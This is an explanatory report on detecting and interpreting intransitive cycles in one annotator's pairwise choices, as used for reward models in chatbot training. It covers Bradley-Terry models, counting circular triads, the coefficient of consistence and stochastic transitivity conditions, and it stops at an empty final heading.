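# Intransitive cycles in an individual annotator's pairwise choices: how to detect, interpret and resolve them

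## Pairwise choices, transitivity and cycles

In a pairwise comparison, a judge looks at two options and says which is better. Psychologists have measured attitudes and tastes this way since the 1920s, and AI developers now collect much of the human feedback used to train chatbots in the same form. The method is practical because most people find it much easier to pick the better of two wines than to rank thirty. Combining the separate answers afterwards is more difficult.

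An annotator is the single judge who makes the choices, usually a person but sometimes a language model. For example, an annotator might compare three chatbot replies to a question about repairing a boiler, two at a time. Reply A is brief, B adds a paragraph of detail, and C adds another paragraph to B. The annotator picks A over B because the extra paragraph isn't worth reading, and picks B over C for the same reason. But when comparing A with C, the annotator picks C because the difference in content is now obvious.

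A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the three choices form a cycle, which statisticians also call a circular triad. Each reply beats one of the others and loses to the other, so the annotator has no best or worst reply. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains cycles as the result of different attributes dominating different comparisons. But the annotator could have given the same three answers after misreading reply B or growing more patient halfway through, so the cause can't be identified from the answers alone.

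Transitivity requires that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. The rule applies to preferences, but researchers can directly observe only choices, and much of the dispute over cycles comes from the difference between the two.

Three options make three pairs, and two possible answers per pair give eight patterns of answers. Six of them match some ordering of the options and two are cycles, one in each direction, as Birnbaum (2020) sets out in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*. Any longer cycle includes three options that form a cycle of their own. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beat A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beat C, then A, C and D do. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove the general version for majority votes in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*,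 and it also applies to one annotator's answers if every pair has a winner. Researchers therefore count cyclic triads. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) rescales this count into an index called the coefficient of consistence to check how well a ranking can summarize a set of choices.

Real annotators produce cycles, though how often depends a lot on the task. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) reports a participant who compared three ways of dividing a budget into percentage shares and chose 25/50/25 over 42/32/26, 42/32/26 over 25/32/43, and then 25/32/43 over 25/50/25. In that study, 69 of the 76 participants gave transitive answers in every group of options. The display also seems to matter. In the experiments behind *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026), people made transitive choices much more often when the layout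 made it easy to take in each option as a whole.

Language models can also make cyclic choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked GPT-OSS 20B whom a runaway car should sacrifice. It selected a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly selected the old woman over the athlete.

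### Why one score per option cannot produce a cycle

Suppose somebody wants to give each reply a score, so that the preferred reply in every pair has the higher number. For the boiler replies, A's score must exceed B's, B's must exceed C's, and C's must exceed A's. Chain these together and A's score must exceed itself. The same thing shows up in the differences. Writing s(A) for the score of A, and so on,

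[s(A) − s(B)] + [s(B) − s(C)] + [s(C) − s(A)] = 0

whatever the scores are, so the three differences cannot all be positive. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, put the point in terms of utility, the economist's name for such a score: real numbers are transitively ordered, so preferences that a real-valued utility represents must be transitive as well. Giving up transitivity therefore puts the concept of utility itself in doubt, along with nearly every theory built on it.

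An annotator who sees the same pair twice may also give a different answer the second time, which is called a reversal. Models of choice therefore usually predict a choice probability, p(x,y), the chance that the annotator picks x when offered x and y. If the annotator must always pick one of the two, p(x,y) and p(y,x) add up to 1.

The most widely used model of this type is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option one score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability through the logistic function:

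p(x,y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[s(x) − s(y)]))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a larger gap pushes the probability towards 0 or 1. If replies A, B and C have scores 2, 1 and 0, then p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both about 0.73, and p(A,C) is about 0.88.

These probabilities can never cycle. If A is more likely than not to beat B, and B to beat C, then A is more likely than not to beat C. A single round of answers can still be cyclic by chance. If the three answers are independent, the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12, or about 6.4%. The opposite cycle is equally likely, as it always is under Bradley-Terry, because the score differences around a cycle sum to zero. An annotator whose underlying scores are perfectly ordered would therefore give cyclic answers in about one round in eight.

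The Bradley-Terry model fails when an annotator's choice probabilities themselves form a cycle. If p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A) are all two thirds, and each pair has the same number of answers, the best-fitting scores are equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair. Anyone who looked only at the scores would conclude that the annotator has no preference among the replies.

To represent the cycle, a model needs a value for each pair of options, not just a score for each option. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use a function v(x,y) for the strength of preference for x over y. The only restriction is that swapping the options flips the sign. Ordinary utility is the special case where v(x,y) is the difference between the two options' scores. In general, v(A,B), v(B,C) and v(C,A) can all equal 1, which represents a cycle. *Transitivity Meets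 Cyclicity* (2026) describes a similar construction for language models, the General Preference Model, which represents each reply as a vector and computes a preference score from the two replies' vectors.

Most chatbot developers stay with the single score. They train a reward model, which learns from preference data to score an AI system's outputs. In *Lecture 8*, from a course on training chatbots, Lambert reports that almost everyone trains this model with a Bradley-Terry objective on pairs reduced to a chosen and a rejected reply.

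### One annotator or several

A group can produce a cycle even when nobody in it has one. Regenwetter and colleagues give the standard example, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Three people rank three options from best to worst:

| Person | Order |
|---|---|
| First | x, y, z |
| Second | y, z, x |
| Third | z, x, y |

Suppose three people rank three options from best to worst. The first ranks them x, y, z, the second y, z, x, and the third z, x, y. The first and third people prefer x to y, the first and second prefer y to z, and the second and third prefer z to x. These two-thirds majorities form a cycle, although no individual's ranking contains one.

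Much of the work on cycles in chatbot training is about this group version. Liu and colleagues prove that, if no vote is tied, some reward function agrees with every majority preference exactly when those preferences contain no cycle. They assume that each labeler has a strict ranking because, they argue, it would be impossible to align a model with a person whose preferences are cyclic. Even under this assumption, majority cycles aren't very rare. Three replies can be ranked in six orders, and in their simulation about 6% of the ways of dividing a population among those orders gave a cyclic majority.

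Pooled data is therefore weak evidence about any one person. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) examined 57,477 votes on 64 language models from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers. The votes were more cyclic than sampling noise around a Bradley-Terry model would explain (p = 0.008). But *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* notes that pooling votes across many people and prompts, as this dataset does, can create cycles by itself.

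Pooling can also hide individual cycles. If half of a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the other half has the reverse cycle, then every pair splits 50-50 and the group looks indifferent. To find a cycle within one annotator, a researcher needs that annotator's answers to all three pairs. From here on, this report discusses group cycles only where they help to explain individual ones.

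### What a forced choice leaves out

In a forced choice, the annotator must pick one of the two options, so every recorded answer has a winner, even when the annotator had no preference. Regenwetter and colleagues object that people facing complicated trade-offs may well be indifferent between two options or have no settled view, and that allowing neither answer risks creating artifacts.

A cycle can be an artifact of forcing the annotator to choose. An annotator who finds three replies equally good and tosses a fair coin for each pair will produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight equally likely patterns are cycles. Cycles can also arise when some differences are too small to notice. Suppose B is very slightly better than A, and C very slightly better than B, so that the annotator can't tell A from B or B from C but can tell that C is better than A. If forced to answer,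 the annotator picks C over A and guesses on the other two pairs. One time in four, the guesses are A over B and B over C, which completes a cycle even though only one of the three choices reflects a preference.

Annotators seem to meet such pairs regularly. Chatbot Arena lets voters declare a tie, and *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found that ties concentrate where the two models' win rates are close. Chawla and colleagues report that language models pressed to choose, especially in difficult ethical cases, may state that they are picking at random. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) assumes that human labelers also pick at random when they must choose between tied replies, and argues that a reward model trained on the resulting data will misjudge how strongly people prefer one reply to another.

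In some datasets, answers are converted to forced choices only after the annotator has finished. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, from Anthropic's early work, with no midpoint. The eight-point scale records whether a preference was slight or strong, but the developers then reduced each answer to a binary signal for the reward model, which removed that distinction.

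A single forced answer doesn't show how consistently an annotator prefers one item, but repeating the question helps. One answer in favor of A could come from an annotator who would pick A every time or from one who would pick A 51% of the time. In a 1969 experiment, the psychologist Amos Tversky showed each participant all ten pairs from a set of five gambles, 20 times per pair, with decoy questions in between to keep people from simply remembering their last answer. Those 200 choices per person, not counting decoys, are enough to distinguish a near coin toss from a firm preference, but they don't give a precise estimate. For a pair near 50-50, the standard error on 20 independent answers is about 11 percentage points. Repetition is more practical with language models. Chawla and colleagues used sets of 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs, and gave every pair to each model in both orders and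 under four wordings, with repeated samples of each.

Repeating the choices even once can show that many cycles don't persist. Birnbaum reanalyzed an experiment by David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna in which 100 people chose among sets of three gambles in two rounds. For one set, 59 people gave the same cyclic pattern in the first round. In the second round, 26 of them repeated it and 33 did not, including 8 who reversed all three answers, producing the opposite cycle. The participants had ranked the gambles between rounds, which may have nudged some of them towards a consistent order. Still, the first round alone could not have distinguished the people who would repeat the cycle from those who would not.

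### Three readings of a cycle

Researchers have proposed three main accounts of what a cycle in one annotator's choices means:

- The annotator has one stable, transitive order and sometimes answers against it by mistake.
- The annotator has a transitive order at every moment, but the order changes from one choice to another, and the cycle comes from putting those choices together.
- The annotator's preference is itself cyclic, so the cycle would remain if all error were removed.

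Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call the interpretation of the evidence "strongly contested". The accounts can also be true together, since an annotator with shifting or cyclic preferences can still make mistakes.

Anyone who builds a ranking or a reward model has to choose among these accounts, if only by default, because each calls for different handling of the same data. If the boiler cycle was a mistake, the builder can ask again and average the answers, and a single score per reply is enough. If the annotator's order changes, more answers will produce a stable average, but that average may match no order the annotator ever held. It then makes more sense to find out what changes the order, such as the time of day or the user the annotator has in mind, or to fit several sets of scores. If the preference really is cyclic, asking again will confirm the cycle. Any ranking of A, B and C must then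 contradict the annotator on at least one pair, so the builder has to choose which pair to contradict or stop using a single score per reply.

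## Counting the cycles in one annotator's choices

Three replies can be checked for a cycle by eye, but thirty replies contain 4,060 sets of three. In 1940, Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published a method for counting the cyclic sets using only the number of times each reply won. It assumes that the annotator compared every pair once and always picked a winner.

The shortcut works by counting the triples that are not cycles. If three options don't form a cycle, exactly one of them beats the other two. An option that won a comparisons is therefore the winner of C(a,2) = a(a − 1)/2 such triples, one for each pair of options it beat. Adding these up over all the options gives the number of orderly triples, and the remaining triples must be cycles. If there are n options and option i won a_i comparisons, the number of cycles is

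T = C(n,3) − Σ C(a_i,2)

where C(n,3) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 is the number of triples.

Suppose an annotator compares every pair of five replies, A to E, and always prefers the one earlier in the alphabet, except that E beats A. Replies A and B win three comparisons each, C wins two, and D and E win one each. That makes 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7 orderly triples out of 10, which leaves three cycles. In each cycle, A beats one of the middle replies, that reply beats E, and E beats A.

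The wins also determine the largest possible count. They always add up to the number of pairs, and Kułakowski (2017), in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*, proves that the number of cycles is greatest when the options share the wins as evenly as possible. The reason is that C(a,2) grows faster than a, so moving a win from a strong option to a weak one reduces the number of orderly triples. The maximum is

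T_max = (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd, and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even.

For five replies this is 5, which happens when every reply wins twice. The coefficient of consistence is then

zeta = 1 − T/T_max

Zeta equals 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible. In the example, it is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

### Comparing the count with random choice

If every choice is random, a quarter of all triples are cycles on average, so the expected count is C(n,3)/4. For five replies, that is 2.5 cycles and an average zeta of 0.5. The annotator in the example followed a clear order on nine of the ten pairs but still produced more cycles than random choice does on average.

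An annotator who chooses by coin toss has an average zeta of 3/(n + 1) for odd n and 3/(n + 2) for even n, which is 0.75 with three options, 0.5 with five and about 0.09 with thirty. A zeta of 0 therefore doesn't indicate random choice, and a zeta of 0.5 is only average for chance with five options but far better than chance with thirty.

Kendall and Babington Smith also worked out how often random choice would produce each possible count, which allows a significance test. If very few coin-tossers would make as few cycles as the annotator did, the annotator probably wasn't choosing at random. Iida, in *Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix*, gives the cut-offs for up to nine options:

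| Options | Triples | Maximum cycles | Average under random choice | Most cycles allowed at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | no count qualifies |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | no count qualifies |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | no count qualifies |
| 6 | 20 | 8 | 5 | 1 (just over 5%) |
| 7 | 35 | 14 | 8.75 | 3 |
| 8 | 56 | 20 | 14 | 7 |
| 9 | 84 | 30 | 21 | 13 |

With five or fewer options, an annotator's choices cannot differ significantly from chance at the 5% level, even if they contain no cycles. With five options, coin tosses would produce a set of choices without cycles 11.7% of the time.

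For larger sets Kendall offered a chi-square approximation:

χ² = [8/(n − 4)] × [C(n,3)/4 − T] + ν, with ν = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/(n − 4)² degrees of freedom.

A high value means fewer cycles than chance would give. The formula divides by n − 4, so it needs at least five options. R Documentation's *Circular Triads (Intransitive Cycles)*, the manual page for a free program that runs the test, warns that the approximation may be wrong with fewer than eight. The program uses exact tables for small sets of options. It can also simulate the test, by default using 2,000 sets of random choices for comparison.

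Kendall and Babington Smith's paper includes the choices of a dog that was offered six foods, two at a time. The University of Tübingen uses the dog's results as a worked example, with five cycles out of a possible eight, a zeta of 0.375 and a p-value of 0.51. Five is exactly the average for coin tossing, so the count alone doesn't show that the dog had preferences. However, four of the five cycles involve the same choice, apple over meat. The dog otherwise always chose meat and never chose apple. Reversing that one choice would leave a single cycle, among biscuit, pear and cheese.

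### Slater's alternative

Return to the five replies, and suppose that E no longer beats A but C does. Again only one answer departs from the order ABCDE. This time there is just one cycle, and zeta doubles:

| Answer that departs from ABCDE | Wins of A, B, C, D, E | Cycles | Zeta |
|---|---|---|---|
| E beats A | 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.4 |
| C beats A | 3, 3, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

Reversing the choice between two options that are k places apart in an otherwise perfect order creates k − 1 cycles, one for each option between them. Reversing the choice between two neighbors creates none, because the result is a different order.

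In 1961 Patrick Slater proposed a measure that avoids this dependence on distance. Slater's index is the smallest number of answers that would have to be reversed to leave a perfect order. It is 1 for both annotators in the table and 2 for the dog. Computing it takes more work than counting wins, because finding the nearest order gets hard as the set grows.

Regenwetter and colleagues use a more extreme case to argue that a positive cycle count doesn't show how far someone is from being transitive. A decision maker prefers higher-numbered octagons to lower-numbered ones, except that octagon 0 beats octagon 2. The same person prefers higher-numbered triangles too, except that triangle 0 beats triangle 101. Reversing one choice in each set would restore the order, yet the octagons contain one cycle and the triangles contain 100.

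Zeta makes this difference look much smaller. With 102 shapes of each kind, the maximum is 44,200 cycles, so zeta is above 0.99 for both. The distortion is worst in small sets, since a single reversal can lower zeta by up to 0.6 with five options, 0.2 with ten and 0.025 with thirty. Anyone who asks an annotator about four or five replies at a time, a convenient number for collecting feedback, should therefore be wary of zeta.

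Slater's index isn't obviously always better, though. If A is excellent and E is terrible, picking E over A is stranger than picking C over A, and it seems reasonable for a measure of inconsistency to count it as worse. But if the annotator just clicked the wrong button, the distance between the replies is irrelevant. Slater's index also needs a baseline, because with five options, choices made by coin toss are within one reversal of a perfect order about 59% of the time. For sets this small, neither measure distinguishes a careful annotator who slipped once from a careless one.

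### What the count can show about an attentive annotator

An annotator who is paying attention can easily do better than chance. According to the cut-offs above, someone who compares nine options can make 13 cycles, nearly half the maximum, and still do significantly better than chance. That shows only that the annotator wasn't choosing at random. It would be more useful to know whether the annotator made more cycles than occasional slips would produce. For example, an annotator who contradicts a fixed order on a random 10% of pairs turns 9% of triples into cycles, compared with 25% for one who chooses at random.

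Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, also criticize the classical theory for treating every option as equally likely to beat every other, which they call "often unrealistic in applications". In their model, each option has a hidden type, drawn at random, and the types of two options determine the chance that one beats the other. Coin tossing and a version of the Bradley-Terry model are special cases. Under this model, zeta estimates a fixed quantity, and they show how to compute a confidence interval for that quantity without assuming random choice.

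Under coin tossing, the cycle count typically varies by an amount proportional to n^1.5, but in the general case the amount is proportional to n^2.5. The variation is larger because some options take part in more cycles than others, so the count depends on which options happen to be in the set. A margin of error from the coin-tossing formula would therefore be much too narrow for a large set. The guarantee for the general case holds only as the number of options grows, so it doesn't cover a comparison of five replies.

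Even a reliable count doesn't show whether the cycles come from the annotator or the options. Iida points out that researchers use the same test in two opposite ways. In sensory research, such as tasting, they assume the products have a true order and use the count to check the taster. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method for turning a decision maker's comparisons into numerical weights, Iida assumes the decision maker is competent and uses the count to check whether the options have an order at all. Kendall and Babington Smith had already listed several reasons other than carelessness for a high count. The differences may be too small for the judge to notice, the quality being judged may not lie on a single scale, or several effects may be operating at once.

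Some evidence suggests that the number of cycles depends on both the person and the material. *Intransitivity on paired comparisons instruments* (1977) gave 634 students three questionnaires of 190 pairs each, on vocational needs, preferences in a mate and preferences in food. The number of cycles was related to characteristics of the respondent, but also differed overall between the three topics. So a lower zeta than a colleague's is much better evidence that an annotator is inconsistent when both judged the same options.

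The number of cycles also depends on how the answers were collected. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), professional designers compared four AI-generated images for each prompt, in all six possible pairs. Five designers judged 80 prompts on each of nine criteria, which makes 3,600 sets of answers. Random answers would produce about one cycle per set, but the released data contain none. Even independent slips on just 1% of pairs would have produced around 140 cycles. A likely explanation is that the answers weren't independent. The designers saw the pairs for a prompt one after another and continued "until their ranking was settled", so they could remember their earlier choices and stick to them. The result shows that these designers could settle on an order, but it isn't a good estimate of how consistent they would be if they judged each pair afresh.

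A perfect zeta also doesn't mean that the annotator would give the same order again. *Can LLMs Rank?* describes a judge who picks a random order in each round and answers every pair accordingly. Each round has a zeta of 1, but the rounds agree only by luck. A judge could also repeat the same cycles in every round. *Can LLMs Rank?* found a similar separation between zeta and repeatability when it had three small language models prioritize homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. A Llama model had the highest zeta on all four datasets. A Qwen model had the lowest on three of them, but its rankings were the most consistent across samples of comparisons on all four.

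Regenwetter and colleagues raise a further objection to testing for "more cycles than chance", or for more cycles in a predicted direction than in the reverse. They report from their earlier work that one of these approaches leads to a self-contradiction and that the other can confirm two incompatible theories with the same data. They accept a count of zero as a sign of transitivity, but find that a higher count needn't mean a worse fit to a transitive model.

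### Missing pairs and ties

The formula for T needs an answer to every pair, and thirty replies already make 435 pairs. If an annotator answers only some of them, the wins no longer determine the number of cycles. *Can LLMs Rank?* instead looks only at triples in which all three pairs have answers, finds the share that are cycles, and rescales it:

estimated zeta = 1 − (share of complete triples that are cycles) × C(n,3)/T_max

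Suppose an annotator answers a random 40% of the pairs among thirty replies. Each triple has a 0.4³, or 6.4%, chance of having all three pairs answered, which leaves about 260 complete triples. If 13 of these are cycles, the share is 5%. For thirty replies, C(n,3)/T_max is 3.625, so the estimated zeta is 1 − 0.05 × 3.625, or about 0.82. In a simulation with thirty options and a true zeta of about 0.86, these estimates were right on average even when only a fifth of the pairs were answered, although individual estimates varied more.

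The method works only if the selection of pairs is independent of the annotator's answers. Many annotation tools save time by skipping any pair whose answer seems to follow from earlier ones. If A beat B and B beat C, for example, they never show A against C. Such a tool will never record a cycle, however inconsistent the annotator is.

The same rescaling makes zeta a poor way to compare sets of different sizes. If 5% of triples are cycles, zeta is 0.9 with five options, 0.82 with thirty and close to 0.8 with several hundred. The share of cyclic triples is easier to compare. *Can LLMs Rank?* found that this share stayed roughly constant for the language models it tested as the number of options grew, whereas it would shrink under a Bradley-Terry model with evenly spaced scores. This is weak evidence against that model, because the smaller sets were random subsets of the larger ones, and a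 random subset has the same share of cycles on average whatever process produced the answers.

When annotators can declare ties, they can contradict a ranking without completing a cycle. Kułakowski counts two such patterns as inconsistent. In one, the annotator calls A and B equal, prefers B to C, and prefers C to A. In the other, the annotator calls A equal to B and B equal to C, but prefers A to C. An analyst can't count either pattern from wins alone, and so has to check every triple.

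Ties also raise the maximum. With four options and no ties, at most two of the four triples can be cycles. With ties, all four can be inconsistent. To find the worst case for any n, Kułakowski splits the options into two halves, makes every comparison between the halves a tie, and makes each half as cyclic as possible. Every triple that includes options from both halves is then inconsistent. Writing h and k for the sizes of the halves, which differ by one if n is odd, the new maximum is

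Y(n) = C(n,3) − [C(h,3) − T_max(h)] − [C(k,3) − T_max(k)]

and the adjusted zeta is 1 minus the number of inconsistent triples divided by Y(n). For five options Y is 10, twice the maximum without ties. In large sets up to 81% of triples can be inconsistent, compared with 25% when every answer has a winner.

However, the adjusted index penalizes people for failing to notice small differences. An annotator who can't tell A from B or B from C, but prefers A to C, breaks no rule about strict preferences, yet Kułakowski's index counts these answers the same way as a cycle. To avoid this, Iida removes ties before counting. Two tied options become one if they have the same results against every other option. Otherwise, the decision maker must reconsider the answers, and if the conflict remains, one of the options is dropped. This is reasonable for reaching a decision, but it discards some evidence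 about the annotator. When studying the annotator, it would be safer to keep the ties and report strict cycles separately from the other two patterns.

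## Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity and how they are tested

Transitivity is a rule about fixed preferences, so it doesn't directly apply to an annotator who picks x over y 14 times out of 20. Regenwetter and colleagues call this problem "Luce's challenge", after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. A researcher must first restate the rule in terms of choice probabilities, then find a statistical test that suits that version.

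The restatement usually takes one of three forms. All three concern an annotator who picks x over y at least half the time and y over z at least half the time, so that p(x,y) ≥ 1/2 and p(y,z) ≥ 1/2. They differ in how high p(x,z) must then be:

| Condition | Requirement | If p(x,y) = 0.7 and p(y,z) = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | p(x,z) ≥ 1/2 | at least 0.5 |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | p(x,z) ≥ min[p(x,y), p(y,z)] | at least 0.7 |
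| Strong stochastic transitivity | p(x,z) ≥ max[p(x,y), p(y,z)] | at least 0.8 |

In the example, a p(x,z) of 0.6 meets only the weak condition, 0.75 also meets the moderate one, and 0.85 meets all three. Each condition must hold for every set of three options. The strong condition implies the moderate one, which implies the weak one.

Only a failure of the weak condition produces a cycle. If p(x,z) were 0.4, the annotator would usually pick x over y, y over z and z over x. At 0.6 the annotator's usual choices still give the order x, y, z, even though the moderate and strong conditions fail.

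*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) argues that the weak condition is too lenient to be much use for prediction. That condition allows p(x,z) to be 0.51 even when the other two probabilities are 0.95. The paper uses a slightly stricter version of the moderate condition, in which p(x,z) must exceed the smaller of the other two unless all three are equal. No finite amount of data could distinguish the two versions.

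### Why the Bradley-Terry model implies the strong condition

Under the Bradley-Terry model, p(x,y) ≥ 1/2 means that x's score is at least as high as y's, and p(y,z) ≥ 1/2 means the same for y and z. The gap between x and z is the sum of these two gaps:

s(x) − s(z) = [s(x) − s(y)] + [s(y) − s(z)]

Neither gap is negative, so their sum is at least as large as either gap. A larger gap always gives a higher probability, so p(x,z) is at least as high as both p(x,y) and p(y,z), which is the strong condition.

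A violation of strong transitivity is therefore enough to reject the Bradley-Terry model, even without a cycle. Suppose an annotator's choices show the probabilities 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, with equal numbers of answers for each pair. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put the options in the right order but predict about 0.57, 0.67 and 0.73. The model understates how sure the annotator is about the first two pairs and overstates it for the third.

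Meeting the strong condition doesn't show that the Bradley-Terry model is right. The model multiplies odds along a chain, so 0.7 and 0.8 (odds of 7 to 3 and 4 to 1) imply odds of 28 to 3 for x over z, or a probability of 0.90. A probability of 0.85 would meet the strong condition but not fit the model exactly. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) shows that some sets of probabilities meet the strong condition but are far from anything a model based on score differences can produce. In one of its examples, a buyer always picks the car with better fuel economy if the difference is at least 10 kilometers per liter, and otherwise mostly goes by comfort. The buyer's choices follow a clear order, but no single score per car reproduces the probabilities.

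Researchers disagree about how often the strong condition holds. Shah and colleagues quote a 1997 study by Ballinger and Wilcox, which rejected several standard one-score models but found that strong transitivity "usually survives scrutiny". He and Natenzon cite a 1992 review by Mellers and colleagues, which found that people frequently violate the strong condition but often satisfy the weak and moderate ones. The findings may differ partly because the result depends on which options the researcher chooses.

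### When some pairs are harder to compare

An annotator may be inconsistent about a pair because the two options are hard to compare, not only because they are close in value. The Bradley-Terry model allows only for closeness in value. In an example credited to the statistician L. J. Savage and retold by He and Natenzon, a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. A shopkeeper then brings out an identical bicycle with a bell added. The child picks it over the first bicycle but still can't decide between it and the pony. If the child always preferred the bicycle with the bell to the plain one, strong stochastic transitivity would require the child to pick it over the pony every time too.

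Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo found the same pattern in 1969 when they asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles was larger. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates picked it 85% of the time over the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the one with a different shape. They split evenly between the two equal rectangles, so strong transitivity would require them to pick the larger rectangle at least 85% of the time in both comparisons.

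He and Natenzon describe this with a formula that divides the difference in value by a measure of how different the options are:

p(x,y) = F([u(x) − u(y)] / d(x,y))

Here u is the value of an option, F is an increasing function such as the logistic, and d is a distance that measures how hard two options are to compare. The distance from x to z is never greater than the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z, so if x is easy to compare with y, and y with z, there is a limit to how hard x and z can be to compare. He and Natenzon prove that choice probabilities fit this formula exactly when they meet the moderate condition. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which d is the same for every pair and F is logistic.

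The same problem could easily arise with chatbot replies. An annotator might reliably prefer a reply over a copy of it with one added mistake, yet have no consistent preference between either version and a third reply that takes a different approach.

Pooled data can create the same pattern when no pair is especially hard to compare. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, discusses an experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. This breaks the strong condition, but a group of people with fixed and perfectly consistent tastes could produce it:

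| Share of people | Order from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks |
| 23% | fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's |
| 16% | fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's |

In the two experiments that Si reanalyzed, differences between people explained the violations well. The rectangle percentages are also pooled, and some inmates may have found tall shapes larger than wide ones. An experiment by Soltani, De Martino and Camerer, which He and Natenzon also describe, is less open to this objection. The experimenters adjusted two lotteries for each of 21 students until the student was about equally likely to pick either. The students chose a third lottery, which was better than the first in every respect, 95% of the time over the first but only 78% of the time over the second.

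### The triangle inequality

A different way to restate transitivity is to assume that the annotator has some transitive order at every moment and always answers according to it. The order may vary from one choice to the next. If x is above y 90% of the time, and y is above z 90% of the time, then each of these fails at most 10% of the time. Both must hold at least 80% of the time, and whenever both hold, x is above z. So p(x,z) can't be less than 0.8. In general,

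p(x,y) + p(y,z) − p(x,z) ≤ 1

The triangle inequality requires P(a,b) + P(b,c) − P(a,c) to be at most 1, where P(a,b) is the probability that the annotator chooses a over b. If these three probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, they satisfy weak transitivity because all three are above one half, but they violate the triangle inequality because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1.

Choice probabilities can also satisfy the triangle inequality but break weak transitivity. For example, if p(x,y) = 0.6, p(y,z) = 0.6 and p(x,z) = 0.4, then p(x,y) + p(y,z) − p(x,z) = 0.8, which is below the inequality's limit of 1, but the majority choices form a cycle. An annotator whose preference order is always transitive but changes over time can produce such a cycle. Moderate transitivity always implies the triangle inequality, because p(x,y) + p(y,z) − 1 is never more than the smaller of p(x,y) and p(y,z).

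Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, give an equivalent form that treats both directions of the cycle alike:

1 ≤ p(x,y) + p(y,z) + p(z,x) ≤ 2

The triangle inequality is more restrictive overall than weak transitivity. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010), in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, calculate that with three options, weak transitivity allows 3/4 of all combinations of choice probabilities and the triangle inequality allows 2/3. With five options, the shares are about 12% and 5%. For up to five options, choice probabilities that satisfy every triangle inequality are consistent with some mixture of transitive orders. Larger sets need further conditions, and the number of inequalities grows from 910 for six options to 87,472 for seven and at least 488 million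 for eight.

Regenwetter and colleagues prefer the triangle inequality partly because weak transitivity ignores the difference between a probability of 0.51 and one of 0.99. But neither condition shows whether an annotator's preferences are transitive. Birnbaum and Gutierrez point out that both can hold when the underlying preferences are cyclic. For example, an annotator who follows a cycle half the time and its reverse the other half looks indifferent, as does a group split evenly between the two, and indifference satisfies every condition in this section. Breaking the triangle inequality doesn't prove that a preference is cyclic either. Si gives the example of a person who chooses x over y and y over z with probability 0.9, but x over z with probability only 0.6, because x and z are very hard to compare. This person has a stable order but still breaks the inequality. Ordinary mistakes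 can have the same effect.

### False violations near one half

When an annotator with weak preferences answers each pair several times, the majority answers for the pairs often form a cycle that isn't in the annotator's underlying preferences.

Suppose the true probabilities are p(x,y) = 0.55, p(y,z) = 0.55 and p(x,z) = 0.6. These meet all three conditions and almost exactly fit the Bradley-Terry model. With five answers per pair, the majority favors x over y with probability 0.593, y over z with probability 0.593, and z over x with probability 0.317. The chance of this cycle is 0.593 × 0.593 × 0.317, or 11%. The chance of the reverse cycle is also 11%, so about 22% of such experiments would produce a false violation of weak transitivity. More answers help, but slowly:

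| Answers per pair | Chance of a cycle among the majorities |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 21 | 17% |
| 101 | 4% |

If an annotator is indifferent, so that all three probabilities are exactly one half, the observed proportions will violate the weak condition 25% of the time for any odd number of answers per pair. Ignoring exact ties, they will violate the moderate condition 50% of the time and the strong condition 75% of the time, although the true probabilities satisfy both.

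Raw violation rates are therefore difficult to interpret. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that participants violated weak transitivity in 21% of potential cycles in one set of repeated lottery choices and 15% in another. Near-ties could produce many such violations, and so could lopsided noise, which can lead people to choose their less-preferred option more than half the time.

### Testing every triple at once

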